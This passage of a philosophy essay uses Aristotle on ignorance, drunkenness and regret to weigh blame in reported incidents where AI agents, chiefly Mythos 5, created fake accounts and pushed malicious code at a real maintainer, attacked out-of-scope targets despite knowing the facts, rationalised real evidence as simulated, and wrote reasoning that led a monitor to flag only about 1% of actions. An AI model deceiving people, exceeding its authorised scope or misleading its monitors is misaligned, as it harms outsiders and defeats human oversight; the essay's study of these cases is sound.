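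Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The charge fits best if Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was a person. If it was convinced that the maintainer was a program in the exercise, the fake accounts were more like a bluff in a game, and it would have deceived a human only from ignorance.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much the mistake mattered by supplying more and more of the truth. When an agent's record grows too long for its context, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took such a summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They replaced misleading terms, such as "personas" for the people involved, with neutral ones, and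 then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Others stated that the attack would have consequences for real people, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would not lead to the flag. The researchers ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with a simulator in place of the internet.

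The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack, but it went on attacking as often as before. When the researchers asked it about the attack in separate runs, with about four clarifications in place, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate is unlikely to be below about 86%. The formula gives 0. After the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays. That fall doesn't show that ignorance caused the attacks, because the new section gave an order and the agent already had the facts.

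Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

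All these figures warrant some caution. Opus 5 sorted every result and was also one of the models under test. The simulator seems to have been convincing enough, at least for Mythos 5, which considered in only 9% of replays whether its commands' results were simulated. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it suspected simulation too often. An agent that attacks in a replay because it thinks its surroundings are simulated is right about them, so its behaviour is an uncertain guide to what it would do when wrong.

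### Why the two investigations differ

Anthropic reports that in every replay, one line stating that a server was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. In the Institute's experiment, up to 16 clarifications about a real person never stopped it. But the two teams counted different things. Anthropic's 0% figure covers only publishing the software in one particular way soon after the agent had read the line. Järviniemi and colleagues counted any harmful action against the maintainer, as well as any attempt at or preparation for one, over as many as 50 turns. An agent that held back at first and later resumed the attack could look obedient in the first experiment but not in the second.

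The position of the text probably mattered as well. Anthropic's line was at the top of the output that the model had just received, while the clarifications were scattered through a long summary of earlier work. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it should not touch any others. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one step of its own work came after the reminder, 45% after two steps and 40% after three. The reminder was an order, and a bare fact might lose its effect faster or more slowly, but the same effect could explain a good part of the difference.

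The agents were also at different stages. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 had not yet published anything. In the Institute's, it had already approached the maintainer with a malicious request, and the summary containing the clarifications still listed further attacks among its next steps. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. A test could move Anthropic's line into the middle of a long summary and the Institute's clarifications into the latest output.

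One result from Järviniemi and colleagues makes the Institute's 0 harder to interpret. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer its attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although in most replays the evidence it had seen since the start suggested otherwise. It may therefore have stopped treating the maintainer as real while it worked, in which case the later part of a replay shows how it acts after reading the truth and then reasoning its way to rejecting it. A stricter test would repeat the clarification before each step.

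Even so, the provisional verdict on Mythos 5 has to be harsher in the Institute's case than in Anthropic's. The model had the facts in its context, and when asked at the start of a replay, it usually concluded from them that the attack was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. At most it acted in ignorance, like a drunk who can say that this is his father while raising his fist to hit him. In Levy's terms, it could retrieve the fact, but the fact did not guide what it did. The cause is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a drive to complete the task, which training may have strengthened, but they had no access to the training details.

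They also measured how common such attacks are by placing eight models in 100 invented hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model held back because of facts about the victim. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in their chains of thought was a practical obstacle, whereas the other five mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

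Another doubt about the newer Claude models' better behaviour is that they may have suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The Institute's researchers say they cannot separate the two. If awareness of testing explains it, the models resemble a man who is about to hit his father without recognising him and stops because he notices a policeman. He has learned a fact about his situation, but he still doesn't know that the other man is his father.

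## Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

An agent can pass the counterfactual test and still be to blame. Anthropic's research model would have stopped if it had accepted that its target was real, but it had gathered a good deal of evidence of this and misread it. The drunk who takes another guest's coat is similar, because he got himself too drunk to tell whose it was. In such cases people also ask how the ignorance came about, which Aristotle discusses in III.5.

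### Drink and carelessness in the *Ethics*

Aristotle says that lawmakers punish wrongdoers unless they acted under force or because of ignorance for which they were not responsible. If a man is responsible for his ignorance, lawmakers punish him for the ignorance itself, and they double the penalty if he was drunk (1113b30–1114a10). His reason is that the man had the power not to get drunk, and getting drunk caused his ignorance (*Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*). Lawmakers also punish people for not knowing a law that they ought to know and could easily have learned, and for any other ignorance they think came from carelessness, because those people could have taken care. This applies most directly to the man with the coat, who acted from ignorance but loses the excuse because the ignorance was his own doing.

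Aristotle does not explain in the *Ethics* why a drunk man's penalty should be double a sober man's. Perhaps the drunk did wrong twice, by getting drunk and by hitting someone. But Aristotle gives a different reason in *A Treatise on Government* (an older English title for the *Politics*), where he describes a law of Pittacus, who ruled the city of Mytilene around 600 BC. Pittacus punished a man more for a beating he gave drunk than for one he gave sober, because drunk people are more likely to beat others. He ignored any excuse that drunkenness might offer and considered only the common benefit. A lawmaker could pass this law while believing that drunk attackers are less to blame than sober ones. Aristotle treats the doubled penalties in the *Ethics* as evidence of whom people hold responsible, but if lawmakers doubled them for Pittacus's reason, the evidence is weaker than he suggests.

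Aristotle holds a careless man responsible even if he is the sort of person who doesn't take care, because he became that sort of person by the way he lived, just as others become unjust by cheating. Character forms through practice, as an athlete's ability does, and Aristotle thinks only a senseless person could fail to realise this. The careless man may no longer be able to change, just as a sick man who ignored his doctor cannot get well by wishing. But becoming careless was up to him, in the same way that a man who cannot get back a stone he dropped down a hole could have chosen not to drop it. Aristotle concedes at the end of the chapter that people control only the beginning of their characters, and that the later steps are as hard to notice as the progress of an illness.

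In *Justice* (V.8), Aristotle also distinguishes misfortunes from mistakes. Harm done in ignorance is a misfortune if nobody could reasonably have expected it. It is a mistake if it was to be expected but the person acted without vice, and its origin then lies in him. Later in the chapter, Aristotle refuses to excuse acts done in ignorance because of an unnatural passion. This seems harsh, since hardly anyone would choose to have such a passion. One possible explanation is that people pardon what they can imagine doing themselves. If so, they are unlikely to pardon an AI agent. Few people can imagine wanting to finish an exercise so much that they would spend hours trying to register email accounts to publish malicious software, as Mythos 5 did.

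### Tracing blame to an earlier fault

Many modern philosophers explain blame for ignorant acts much as Aristotle explains it for the drunk. On their view, a person is to blame for what he did from ignorance only if he is to blame for the ignorance, and he is to blame for the ignorance only because of something he did or failed to do earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who starts a treadmill because he mistakes its button for a light switch. He may earlier have thrown away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. Holly Smith calls such a failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark later.

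Miller describes a bookkeeper at a shipping company that secretly traffics people. If nothing in the accounts looks odd, his ignorance excuses him. But if he notices suspicious entries, wonders whether the company is smuggling something, and pushes the thought out of his mind, he is plausibly to blame for helping the traffickers, though perhaps less than if he had known. He never imagined anything as bad as trafficking, but defenders of tracing can say it is enough that he could have foreseen helping to conceal some crime.

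Tracing blame to earlier faults could go on for ever. The man at the treadmill may not have realised that the booklet mattered, and then a still earlier fault has to explain why he didn't. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that a person is to blame only if the chain ends in an act he believed to be wrong when he did it. Rosen adds that we can never be confident that anyone has done such a thing, so we are never justified in blaming a particular person. Aristotle's drunk is an easier case, because he presumably knew that he was drinking and what drink does. The careless man is harder, since he would have had to know, perhaps as a boy, that he was making himself careless. Aristotle says that anyone would know this, but he probably overestimates people's self-knowledge.

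The main objection to tracing comes from cases with no apparent earlier fault. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves her dog in the van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. This has never taken long, but today she walks into a dispute that takes hours to resolve, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Many people would blame her, yet she did nothing wrong in leaving the dog for a few minutes, and she could not have predicted the dispute. Sher and others conclude that she is to blame simply because she could and should have remembered. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this view capacitarianism because it bases blame on capacities a person had and failed to use.

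Neil Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame Alessandra because the bad result leads them to assume that she didn't care enough. But in experiments by Murray and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also cites, people's judgements depended mainly on whether the forgetful person had had a fair opportunity to remember. Biebel (2025), in *Non-Tracing Cases*, defends tracing by arguing that these stories leave out too much. He thinks that once we fill in the details, either the person is directly to blame and no tracing is needed, or there was an earlier fault after all, or we stop blaming the person. This is plausible for Alessandra, since it would matter a good deal whether she had forgotten the dog before. But even if she had always been careful, some people would still think she should have remembered. As Miller notes, though, even conscientious people's capacities sometimes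 fail, so the capacitarian has to explain why a single lapse is a fault and not bad luck.

### What the agents could have recognised

Researchers can partly test the capacitarian's question, whether the agent could have known better, in a language model. Anthropic took each output that Mythos 5 had received during its attack and showed it, without the rest of the record, to fresh copies of the model. The copies rated 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the attack, in its chain of thought, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

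Some of this gap is reasonable. The researchers asked the copies whether each output was real, but nobody asked Mythos 5 during its run. Mythos 5's instructions also said that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to take a real-looking output for a simulated one. The copies saw the outputs without those instructions. So the 79% shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, but not that it should have read 79% of the outputs that way.

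The research model's figures allow a fairer comparison, because they come from a part of its run when it was trying to find out whether the internet was real. Fresh copies read 66% of the evidence from this part as pointing to a real internet, while the model had read 31% as pointing to a real one, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Some of the evidence did favour a simulation, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. But the model tended to make this mistake, reaching the wrong conclusion 75% of the time when Anthropic replayed this part of the run.

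Anthropic has better evidence of bias in what Mythos 5 said when someone questioned its plan. When researchers paused the record and asked, the model sometimes conceded a small chance that it was doing real harm. When they then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of these cases and insisted that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. The question contained no new information about the target, so the model seems to have adjusted its estimate to suit the plan.

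Mythos 5 also became harder to stop as its own work accumulated. The reminder of scope that stopped it in 90% of replays lost more than half its effect after three steps of the model's own work. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. They call it a "momentum effect" and suspect that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. A simpler explanation is that a model gives more weight to whatever it has read most recently. Putting three steps of unrelated work after the reminder would be one way to test this. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, its commitment to the attack would be the better explanation.

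### What could play the part of drink or rage

In an AI agent, the drive to complete the task could act like anger, which both moves a man to strike and keeps him from seeing clearly. The comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything, only that it tends to keep going and to interpret the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The record of its earlier steps is more like drink, since each step makes the next one seem normal but doesn't give the agent a goal.

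In *States of Character Other Than Virtue and Vice* (VII.3), Aristotle explains how a passion can cause such ignorance. A man believes that he should not taste sweet things, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant, and he sees that this one is sweet. His appetite for that pleasure moves him to eat. At that moment he either lacks the particular belief that should have stopped him, or has it only as a drunk "has" the verses of Empedocles he recites. Aristotle also compares him to a beginner who strings together the phrases of a subject without yet understanding it, and to an actor speaking his lines.

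This partly describes Mythos 5. Early in its run it had the general rule, since it wrote that publishing its software in the real library would not be okay. It also had the ability to recognise a real system, as its fresh copies showed. But it didn't connect the two while pursuing the flag.

The comparison fails because Aristotle's speakers say the right words without fully grasping them, as when a drunk recites Empedocles. Mythos 5 mostly said the opposite of what it was able to recognise, and it had an argument ready each time. When security companies' scanners installed its malicious package, for instance, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. This is closer to self-deception than to drunkenness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Susan's friends tell her that she need not pay taxes. She finds their arguments weak but wants to fit in, so she talks herself into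 agreeing, while still believing that not paying is wrong.

There is only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had an underlying belief, as Susan does. Anthropic measured how strongly the model's internal activity resembled the activity that usually precedes words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps". The resemblance was strong at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. The tool that translates internal activity into sentences also produced consistent descriptions of rationalising for 4% of the answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. But the model was writing out an argument at the time, so a phrase like "building a justification" might only describe the text it was writing.

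The condition also ends differently. Aristotle says that the man regains his knowledge as a drunk sobers up or a sleeper wakes, and he leaves the details to natural scientists. Drink changes the body, and its effects take time to wear off. In a model, only the context changes during a run, so a fresh copy without that context is free of the condition from the start. The software twice replaced Mythos 5's record with a summary. After the first summary, the model almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. After the second, it did so at first in about 40% of its answers and later in about 30%. A summary can apparently either remove or preserve whatever was impairing the model's judgement.

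Finally, a model's written reasoning can mislead another model. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses a language model to look for dangerous behaviour, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. In this respect the effect is more like persuasion than drunkenness. Listening to a drunk person doesn't make the listener drunk, but a reader who accepts the model's reasoning makes the same mistake as the model.

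### The man drugged by someone else

Aristotle blames the drunk because he chose to drink. A model does not choose its training or the tasks that people give it. In V.8, Aristotle says that when a man acts in anger, the act starts with whoever enraged him, not with the man himself. He says this to explain why such acts are not premeditated, and he still counts them as unjust. But if an AI agent's drive to finish a task corresponds to anger, that drive also started with someone else.

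Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's bias in its training and found no single cause. Many of its training exercises are simulations, and the company thinks this may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming that nothing was real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Some of these exercises were faulty and left the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried things like guessing passwords instead. However, this behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

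Anthropic did find that it had left something out of Mythos 5's training, a set of exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It had trained one version with these exercises and another without them. Staff worried that the exercises made the model lazy and found the version without them much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, it took a partly trained copy of the model and continued its training with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy's median score fell from 6 to 2, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4. Anthropic had also trained the released version with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which makes it harder to blame the model for not checking.

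Aristotle's answer to the careless man doesn't apply well to a model. Like his athletes, a model becomes what it is partly through practice, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards. But it doesn't choose the exercises or the rewards, and it could not have decided earlier to become more careful, so it seems closer to a man whose drink someone else has spiked.

English courts considered such a man in *R v Kingston*. Tan (1994), in *Involuntary intoxication rejected*, reports that a man called Penn set out to blackmail the defendant by drugging a boy and photographing the defendant sexually abusing him. The defendant said that Penn had secretly drugged him too, and that he would otherwise have controlled his desires. The trial judge told the jury that a drugged intent was still an intent, and they convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but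 in July 1994 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously sided with the prosecution.

Lord Mustill found no legal principle that a man lacks criminal intent just because he is not to blame for how he came to form it. The drug had only released a desire the defendant already had. Lord Mustill acknowledged the instinctive appeal of the idea that nobody should be punished for what ultimately results from something outside his control. But the law does not excuse an irresistible impulse that comes from within, though it may be no more the offender's fault than a drug. He also feared that defendants would invent stories of being drugged, and he thought a judge could account for the drug's effect more justly by adjusting the sentence than a jury could by choosing between guilty and not guilty.

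By contrast, under Australian federal law a person is not criminally responsible for conduct that results from intoxication he did not bring on himself, according to *Involuntary intoxication*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide for lawyers. The guide illustrates the defence with a Queensland case in which a young man drank from a glass that may have contained a hallucinogenic drug. He then went to the house of a neighbour who had known him since childhood and stabbed her repeatedly, and the court acquitted him of attempted murder. According to the guide, someone who uses the federal defence implies that the act was out of character and that he would not have done it without the drug.

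The defendant in *Kingston* knew what he was doing, so his case concerns a loss of restraint rather than ignorance. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Intoxication*, being drunk or drugged is no defence in itself, but it may prevent someone from forming the intention that a crime requires. A man whose spiked drink made him mistake his father for a burglar might therefore have an argument in England that the defendant in *Kingston* did not. Aristotle would presumably excuse him too, because he was not responsible for the ignorance that led him to strike. Aristotle's account gives less of an excuse to a man whom the spiked drink made violent and who would have struck his father even if he had recognised him. He is not to blame for his ignorance, but the blow came from his anger, which was in a sense his own.

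On this comparison, Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment is closest to the defendant in *Kingston*, because it had the facts and attacked anyway. The agents in Anthropic's incidents are more like the man whose spiked drink leads him to mistake one person for another. But training is an odd thing to compare to a drug. A drugged man has an ordinary character that returns when the drug wears off, and the Australian defence relies on the contrast between that character and his conduct while drugged. A model has no earlier character that would count as its real one. Training is more like an upbringing, and people do not usually say that a man's upbringing made him act out of character.

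The conditions evaluators set up in a particular run are a better match for the spiked drink. The evaluators told the agents that there was no internet access but left the connection open, and in some cases gave them tasks that had become impossible and no working way to stop. These conditions explain much of the research model's behavior, since it readily gave up when the researchers offered it a way out. They explain less about Mythos 5, and are not the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time when they read the same record.

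### The people responsible and the agent's own negligence

The people who built and ran these tests were careless in the sense of III.5. They could have checked whether the machines could reach the internet, and they had a strong duty to check because they were asking models to hack with the usual safeguards off. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope, and the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The outside partner built the exercises, but Anthropic ran them and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

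Anthropic could also have foreseen the general kind of harm, though not the details. Its reports on earlier models had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness. Its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. Defenders of tracing could treat each of these gaps as a possible benighting act, though on Zimmerman's and Rosen's view they would also have to show that the staff believed at the time they were doing wrong. Anthropic says it dropped the exercises in accepting failure because it had imperfect information, which suggests that the staff did not believe this.

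González-Martín (2023), in *Ignorancia culpable* ("Culpable ignorance"), rejects that condition. He thinks a person can be to blame for ignorance even if he had no thought of doing wrong at the time, and that engineers have additional duties to find things out because they design the technology. He imagines an air force commander who sends autonomous drones against enemy convoys that turn out to be full of refugees. The commander can plead ignorance only if he looked into the matter carefully enough. The same standard could apply to people who use AI agents, in proportion to what they could find out. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder can hardly be expected to know how it handles Windows junctions, but a company that gives an agent access to its only copy of customers' records should know that agents sometimes delete things.

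The agents were still not careful. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation negligent as well as biased, because it never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even when its plan required things unlikely to be part of an exercise, such as finding cryptocurrency. Mythos 5 also resembles the bookkeeper who pushes a suspicion out of his mind. At step 81 it wrote that the library's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", and at step 82 it decided it was fairly confident of the opposite. Around that time it usually acknowledged, when asked, that its actions could affect real systems. So if Mythos 5 can be at fault at all, a defender of tracing can trace its later ignorance back to this earlier conduct. The evaluators' configuration error can't explain everything, because Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's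 tests, which had no such error.

Opus 4.7 is more like Alessandra. It almost never asked itself whether it had permission, so there is no moment at which it suppressed a doubt. But when researchers asked who exactly had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. The question was leading, since the researchers also asked what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant. Even so, Opus 4.7 had the facts it needed to answer and only had to ask itself the question. A capacitarian would say it should have known. The research model has the best excuse of the three, because it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. When researchers later suggested that it had read the results unfairly, it always conceded at least part of the charge.

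Mythos 5 was negligent in the sense that it fell short of a standard it was able to meet, but "negligent" can also mean that an agent deserves blame for falling short. Aristotle blames the careless man because he made himself careless, which is not true of Mythos 5. A strict defender of tracing would therefore follow the chain past step 81 to the people who decided how to train it. A capacitarian would stop at Mythos 5, because it had the ability and the opportunity to know better. The capacitarian seems right that Mythos 5 should lose the excuse of ignorance, since it had the means to correct its mistake and argued itself out of using them. But that does not show that it deserves the blame a person would deserve. Lord Mustill's solution, to convict the drugged man and take the drug into account in the sentence, separates these two judgements and does not reduce the guilt of whoever supplied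 the drug.

Pittacus would not have needed to settle any of this, because he punished drunks more severely for being dangerous, whatever excuse they had. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model for the same reason. If his law also deterred drinkers, it was because a man deciding whether to have another drink could think about the penalty. With an AI agent, the people who can think about a penalty beforehand are those who choose its training and decide whether to check the connection before a test begins.

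## Why Aristotle makes regret a condition

Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have attacked a real company mostly from ignorance, but on Aristotle's account an act done from ignorance is involuntary only if the agent also regrets it. Aristotle states this condition at 1110b18–24 and 1111a19–21, but never explains why a feeling that comes after an act should affect whether the act was involuntary.

In a hypothetical case, two sons in different houses each hear someone moving about at night, reasonably take him for a burglar, and kill him with a blow. In both houses the dead man is the son's father. One son is appalled, while the other, who has hated his father for years, is pleased. By Aristotle's rule, the appalled son killed his father involuntarily, but the pleased son acted neither voluntarily nor involuntarily. Yet both sons had made the same mistake and struck the same blow before either learned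 whom he had killed.

### A feeling that comes too late

Hall thinks the rule is wrong because calling an act involuntary describes how the person did it, and nothing he feels later can change that. Hall compares regret to memory. If someone seems to remember doing a thing, he probably did it, but whether he did it does not depend on his remembering. Hall therefore drops regret from the definition, which removes the separate class of "not voluntary" acts. On this view, both sons killed their fathers involuntarily.

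Aristotle's remarks about the captain in the storm support Hall. He says that "voluntary" and "involuntary" must be used "with reference to the moment of action". A captain who throws his cargo overboard does so voluntarily, even if he is wretched about it a week later. Aristotle is unlikely to have forgotten this a page later, so there is reason to look for something at the moment of the blow that the later regret could reveal.

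Hall also objects that regret would cancel the excuse. He thinks that to repent of an act, a person must recognise that it was wrong and that he is somehow to blame for it. Anyone who really repents is therefore to blame, so Aristotle would be excusing only people who are to blame. Hall's example is a careful driver who kills a child who darts in front of his car. Any normal driver would be pained, but he could not repent, because he did nothing blameworthy.

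This objection depends heavily on the word "repentance" in Ross's translation. *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance* has "regret" instead, and people regret many things that were not their fault. Héthelyi (2023), in *Megbánásról* ("On regret"), reviews a book by James Warren on regret in ancient philosophy. Its main thesis is that *metameleia* corresponds to what philosophers now call agent-regret. Bernard Williams introduced the term for what a person feels about an event because he brought it about. His best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and deeply regrets it. If Aristotle means agent-regret, Hall's driver can have the feeling that the condition requires. The objection about timing does not depend on the translation.

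### Whether the class is empty

Regret comes after the act, and the counterfactual test also makes it look like an unnecessary condition. By that test, a man acts from ignorance only if he would have held back had he known the truth. But such a man will presumably be sorry when he learns what he has done. Everyone who acts from ignorance would then regret it, and Aristotle's separate class for those who act from ignorance without regret would be empty.

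One solution is to read "from" less strictly, so that acting from ignorance requires only that a mistake leads to the act. Aquinas's hunter, who mistakes his enemy for a stag and kills him, then acts from ignorance, because his mistake led him to shoot, even though he would also have shot if he had recognised the man. He is glad of the result, so his act is not voluntary. The violent drunk still does not act from ignorance, because his failure to recognise his father did not lead him to strike.

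One could also keep the strict test and deny that people always regret what they would not have done knowingly. A man who gets on the wrong train and meets his future wife there would have stayed on the platform if he had known where the train was going, but he is delighted that he got on. The pleased son could be similar. Perhaps he wished his father dead but was too afraid of prison to touch him. He would then have put down the stick if he had recognised his father, but he isn't sorry that he struck him.

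People can also regret something they would have done anyway. Anton (2016), in *Sculpting Character*, points out that a weak-willed person may do something from ignorance and be sorry, even though her weakness might have led her to do much the same with full knowledge. A son who is ashamed of his violent temper might have hit his father even if he had recognised him, and yet be horrified at having killed him. That gives four possible sons, all of whom struck because they took their father for a burglar:

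| | Would have held back had he known | Would have struck anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry when he learns the truth | The loving son | The son with a temper he is ashamed of |
| Not sorry | The son who was too afraid to kill | The son who was waiting for his chance |

Aristotle's rule separates the rows of this table. Yi replaces regret with the question of what the person would have done had they known, which separates the columns, and so counts both sons on the left as acting involuntarily. Yi's example is a couple who push their son hard towards medical school and would never have done so had they known that it would lead him to kill himself. In their case the two questions have the same answer, as they usually do, but the frightened son is an exception. It seems right to say that he would not have killed his father without the mistake, but odd to say that he killed him unwillingly. Yi's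 question is therefore better for finding out what difference the ignorance made, but Aristotle seems to be asking whether the act was against the man's will.

### A will that was opposed all along

A vegetarian enjoys a bowl of soup at a friend's house and learns the next day that the stock was beef. She is upset and might well say that she ate meat against her will, although she didn't feel that way while eating it. Another guest, who eats beef every week, didn't know about the stock either, but nobody would say that he ate it against his will. Her distress the next day revealed a difference between the two guests that was there before the soup arrived.

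Grgić (2023), in *Razlozi za žaljenje* ("Reasons for regret"), reads Aristotle as treating regret as a sign of something that was true at the time of the act. He discusses a doctor who gives a patient poison, believing it to be medicine, and who could not have known better. The doctor may have secretly wished to kill the patient, though he did not mean to do it with this drink. If he feels no regret, he still killed the patient unintentionally and did not do so voluntarily. If he does feel regret, his regret is a sign that the killing was also contrary to his will, in that it went against his intentions, values and character. Anton prefers Susan Sauvé Meyer's similar phrase, that such an act goes "against the grain" of the agent, because it also covers the weak-willed person.

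This answers the objection about timing. The appalled son already did not want to kill his father when he raised the stick. The pleased son had no such aversion. If he was the frightened one, his aversion was to prison.

Yi considers the suggestion that regret is only a symptom, and replies in a footnote that it makes little difference. Aristotle clearly meant to call acts from ignorance involuntary only when regret follows, so any account of him has to preserve that distinction. But one can preserve it and still hold that the real difference between the person who regrets the act and the person who doesn't is what they wanted. A more serious difficulty for the suggestion is that a symptom can be missing when the thing it indicates is present, whereas Aristotle says that an involuntary act must be painful and bring regret.

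### Pain as part of being unwilling

Perhaps Aristotle says "must" because he thinks that being unwilling involves pain. He says that people who act under force act unwillingly and "with pain", and he later argues that because acts done from appetite are pleasant, they are not involuntary. A man dragged out of his house feels this pain while it is happening, but a man who acts from ignorance can feel it only once he finds out what he is doing. On this reading, regret is the ordinary pain of unwillingness, felt late because the person learns the truth late, rather than an extra condition that Aristotle imposes only on the ignorant.

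If so, there should be a case like the pleased son's for force, and there is. A sailor may be longing to go home when a storm carries him there against the captain's orders. The wind moved him and he contributed nothing, but it would be odd to call him unwilling. Yi mentions a similar case, in which a threat compels someone to do a disgraceful thing that he wanted to do anyway. Yi thinks this person acts under compulsion, but that Aristotle would not accept his act as a proper example of a mixed act. Aristotle has no separate name for the glad sailor in III.1, and it is not obvious why ignorance should have a third class when force has none.

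Grgić (2021), in *Ignorance, Involuntariness, and Regret in Aristotle*, also holds that involuntary acts from ignorance are painful for basically the same reason as forced ones. He argues that such acts do not originate in the agent and are better seen as a subclass of lucky events, where luck includes bad luck. The agent feels pain because she is able to act for herself but has become a "mere vehicle of luck", since what she did just happened to her and she contributed nothing to it as an agent.

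This describes the appalled son well. He is used to deciding what he does, and he finds that he has killed his father much as a falling roof tile might have. It explains less about the pleased son, who killed by the same bad luck and doesn't mind. The difference in what they wanted still seems necessary to explain why only one of them is pained.

The claim that the act does not originate in the agent is also open to dispute. Witt (2005), in *Tragic Error and Agent Responsibility*, thinks that Aristotle distinguishes errors from misfortunes by where they originate. She uses an ancient legal puzzle about a boy killed at javelin practice. If the thrower was practising at dusk and hit someone he had not seen, the death originates in him and is an error. If the boy ran across the path of the javelin, the death has two origins, and it is unclear who caused it. In her view Oedipus killed his father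 by an error, so the act originated in him, though he did not know whom he was killing. Aristotle's definition of the voluntary supports this reading, because it lists origin and knowledge separately, and there would be little need for the knowledge condition if an act done in ignorance did not originate in the agent. Grgić could reply that the son contributed the blow but not the killing of a father, and that only the killing of a father was luck. The disagreement would then be mostly about how to describe the act.

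### Regret and character

In Book II of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that we should take the pleasure or pain that follows a person's acts as a sign of his character. So the two sons' feelings may matter because they reveal the sons' characters. Anton argues that a decent person is pained to learn that he has done harm, even when he knows he was not at fault, because he does not want to be associated with anything bad. She says he does not deserve to feel regret but will feel it. Yi cites a later paper of hers, from 2020, for the idea that regret is a self-reactive attitude. Reactive attitudes are responses, such as resentment and gratitude, by which people hold one another to account. In regret, a person responds this way to himself.

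Grgić's 2023 paper describes that response in more detail. Williams took the central thought in regret to be "if only things had been otherwise", but a passenger in the lorry could think that too. Grgić argues that the driver thinks "if only I had done otherwise". The driver goes over things he could have done, such as stopping at the petrol station he passed, although he had no reason to stop. In thinking this way, he treats the death as something he did and takes a limited kind of responsibility for it, which means admitting that he did it and being ready to accept whatever usually follows. This responsibility goes beyond having caused the death, but it need not involve moral or legal guilt.

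This seems to conflict with the 2021 paper, in which the act is painful because it did not come from the agent. The two may be compatible, since the son could be appalled precisely because he has to acknowledge as his own something he never chose. Witt's distinction between accountability and culpability helps reconcile them. Oedipus is accountable, mainly to himself, for killing his father, and he has to work out who he is now that he has done it. He may owe others an explanation or an apology, but he is not culpable, so nobody is entitled to punish him or demand reparation.

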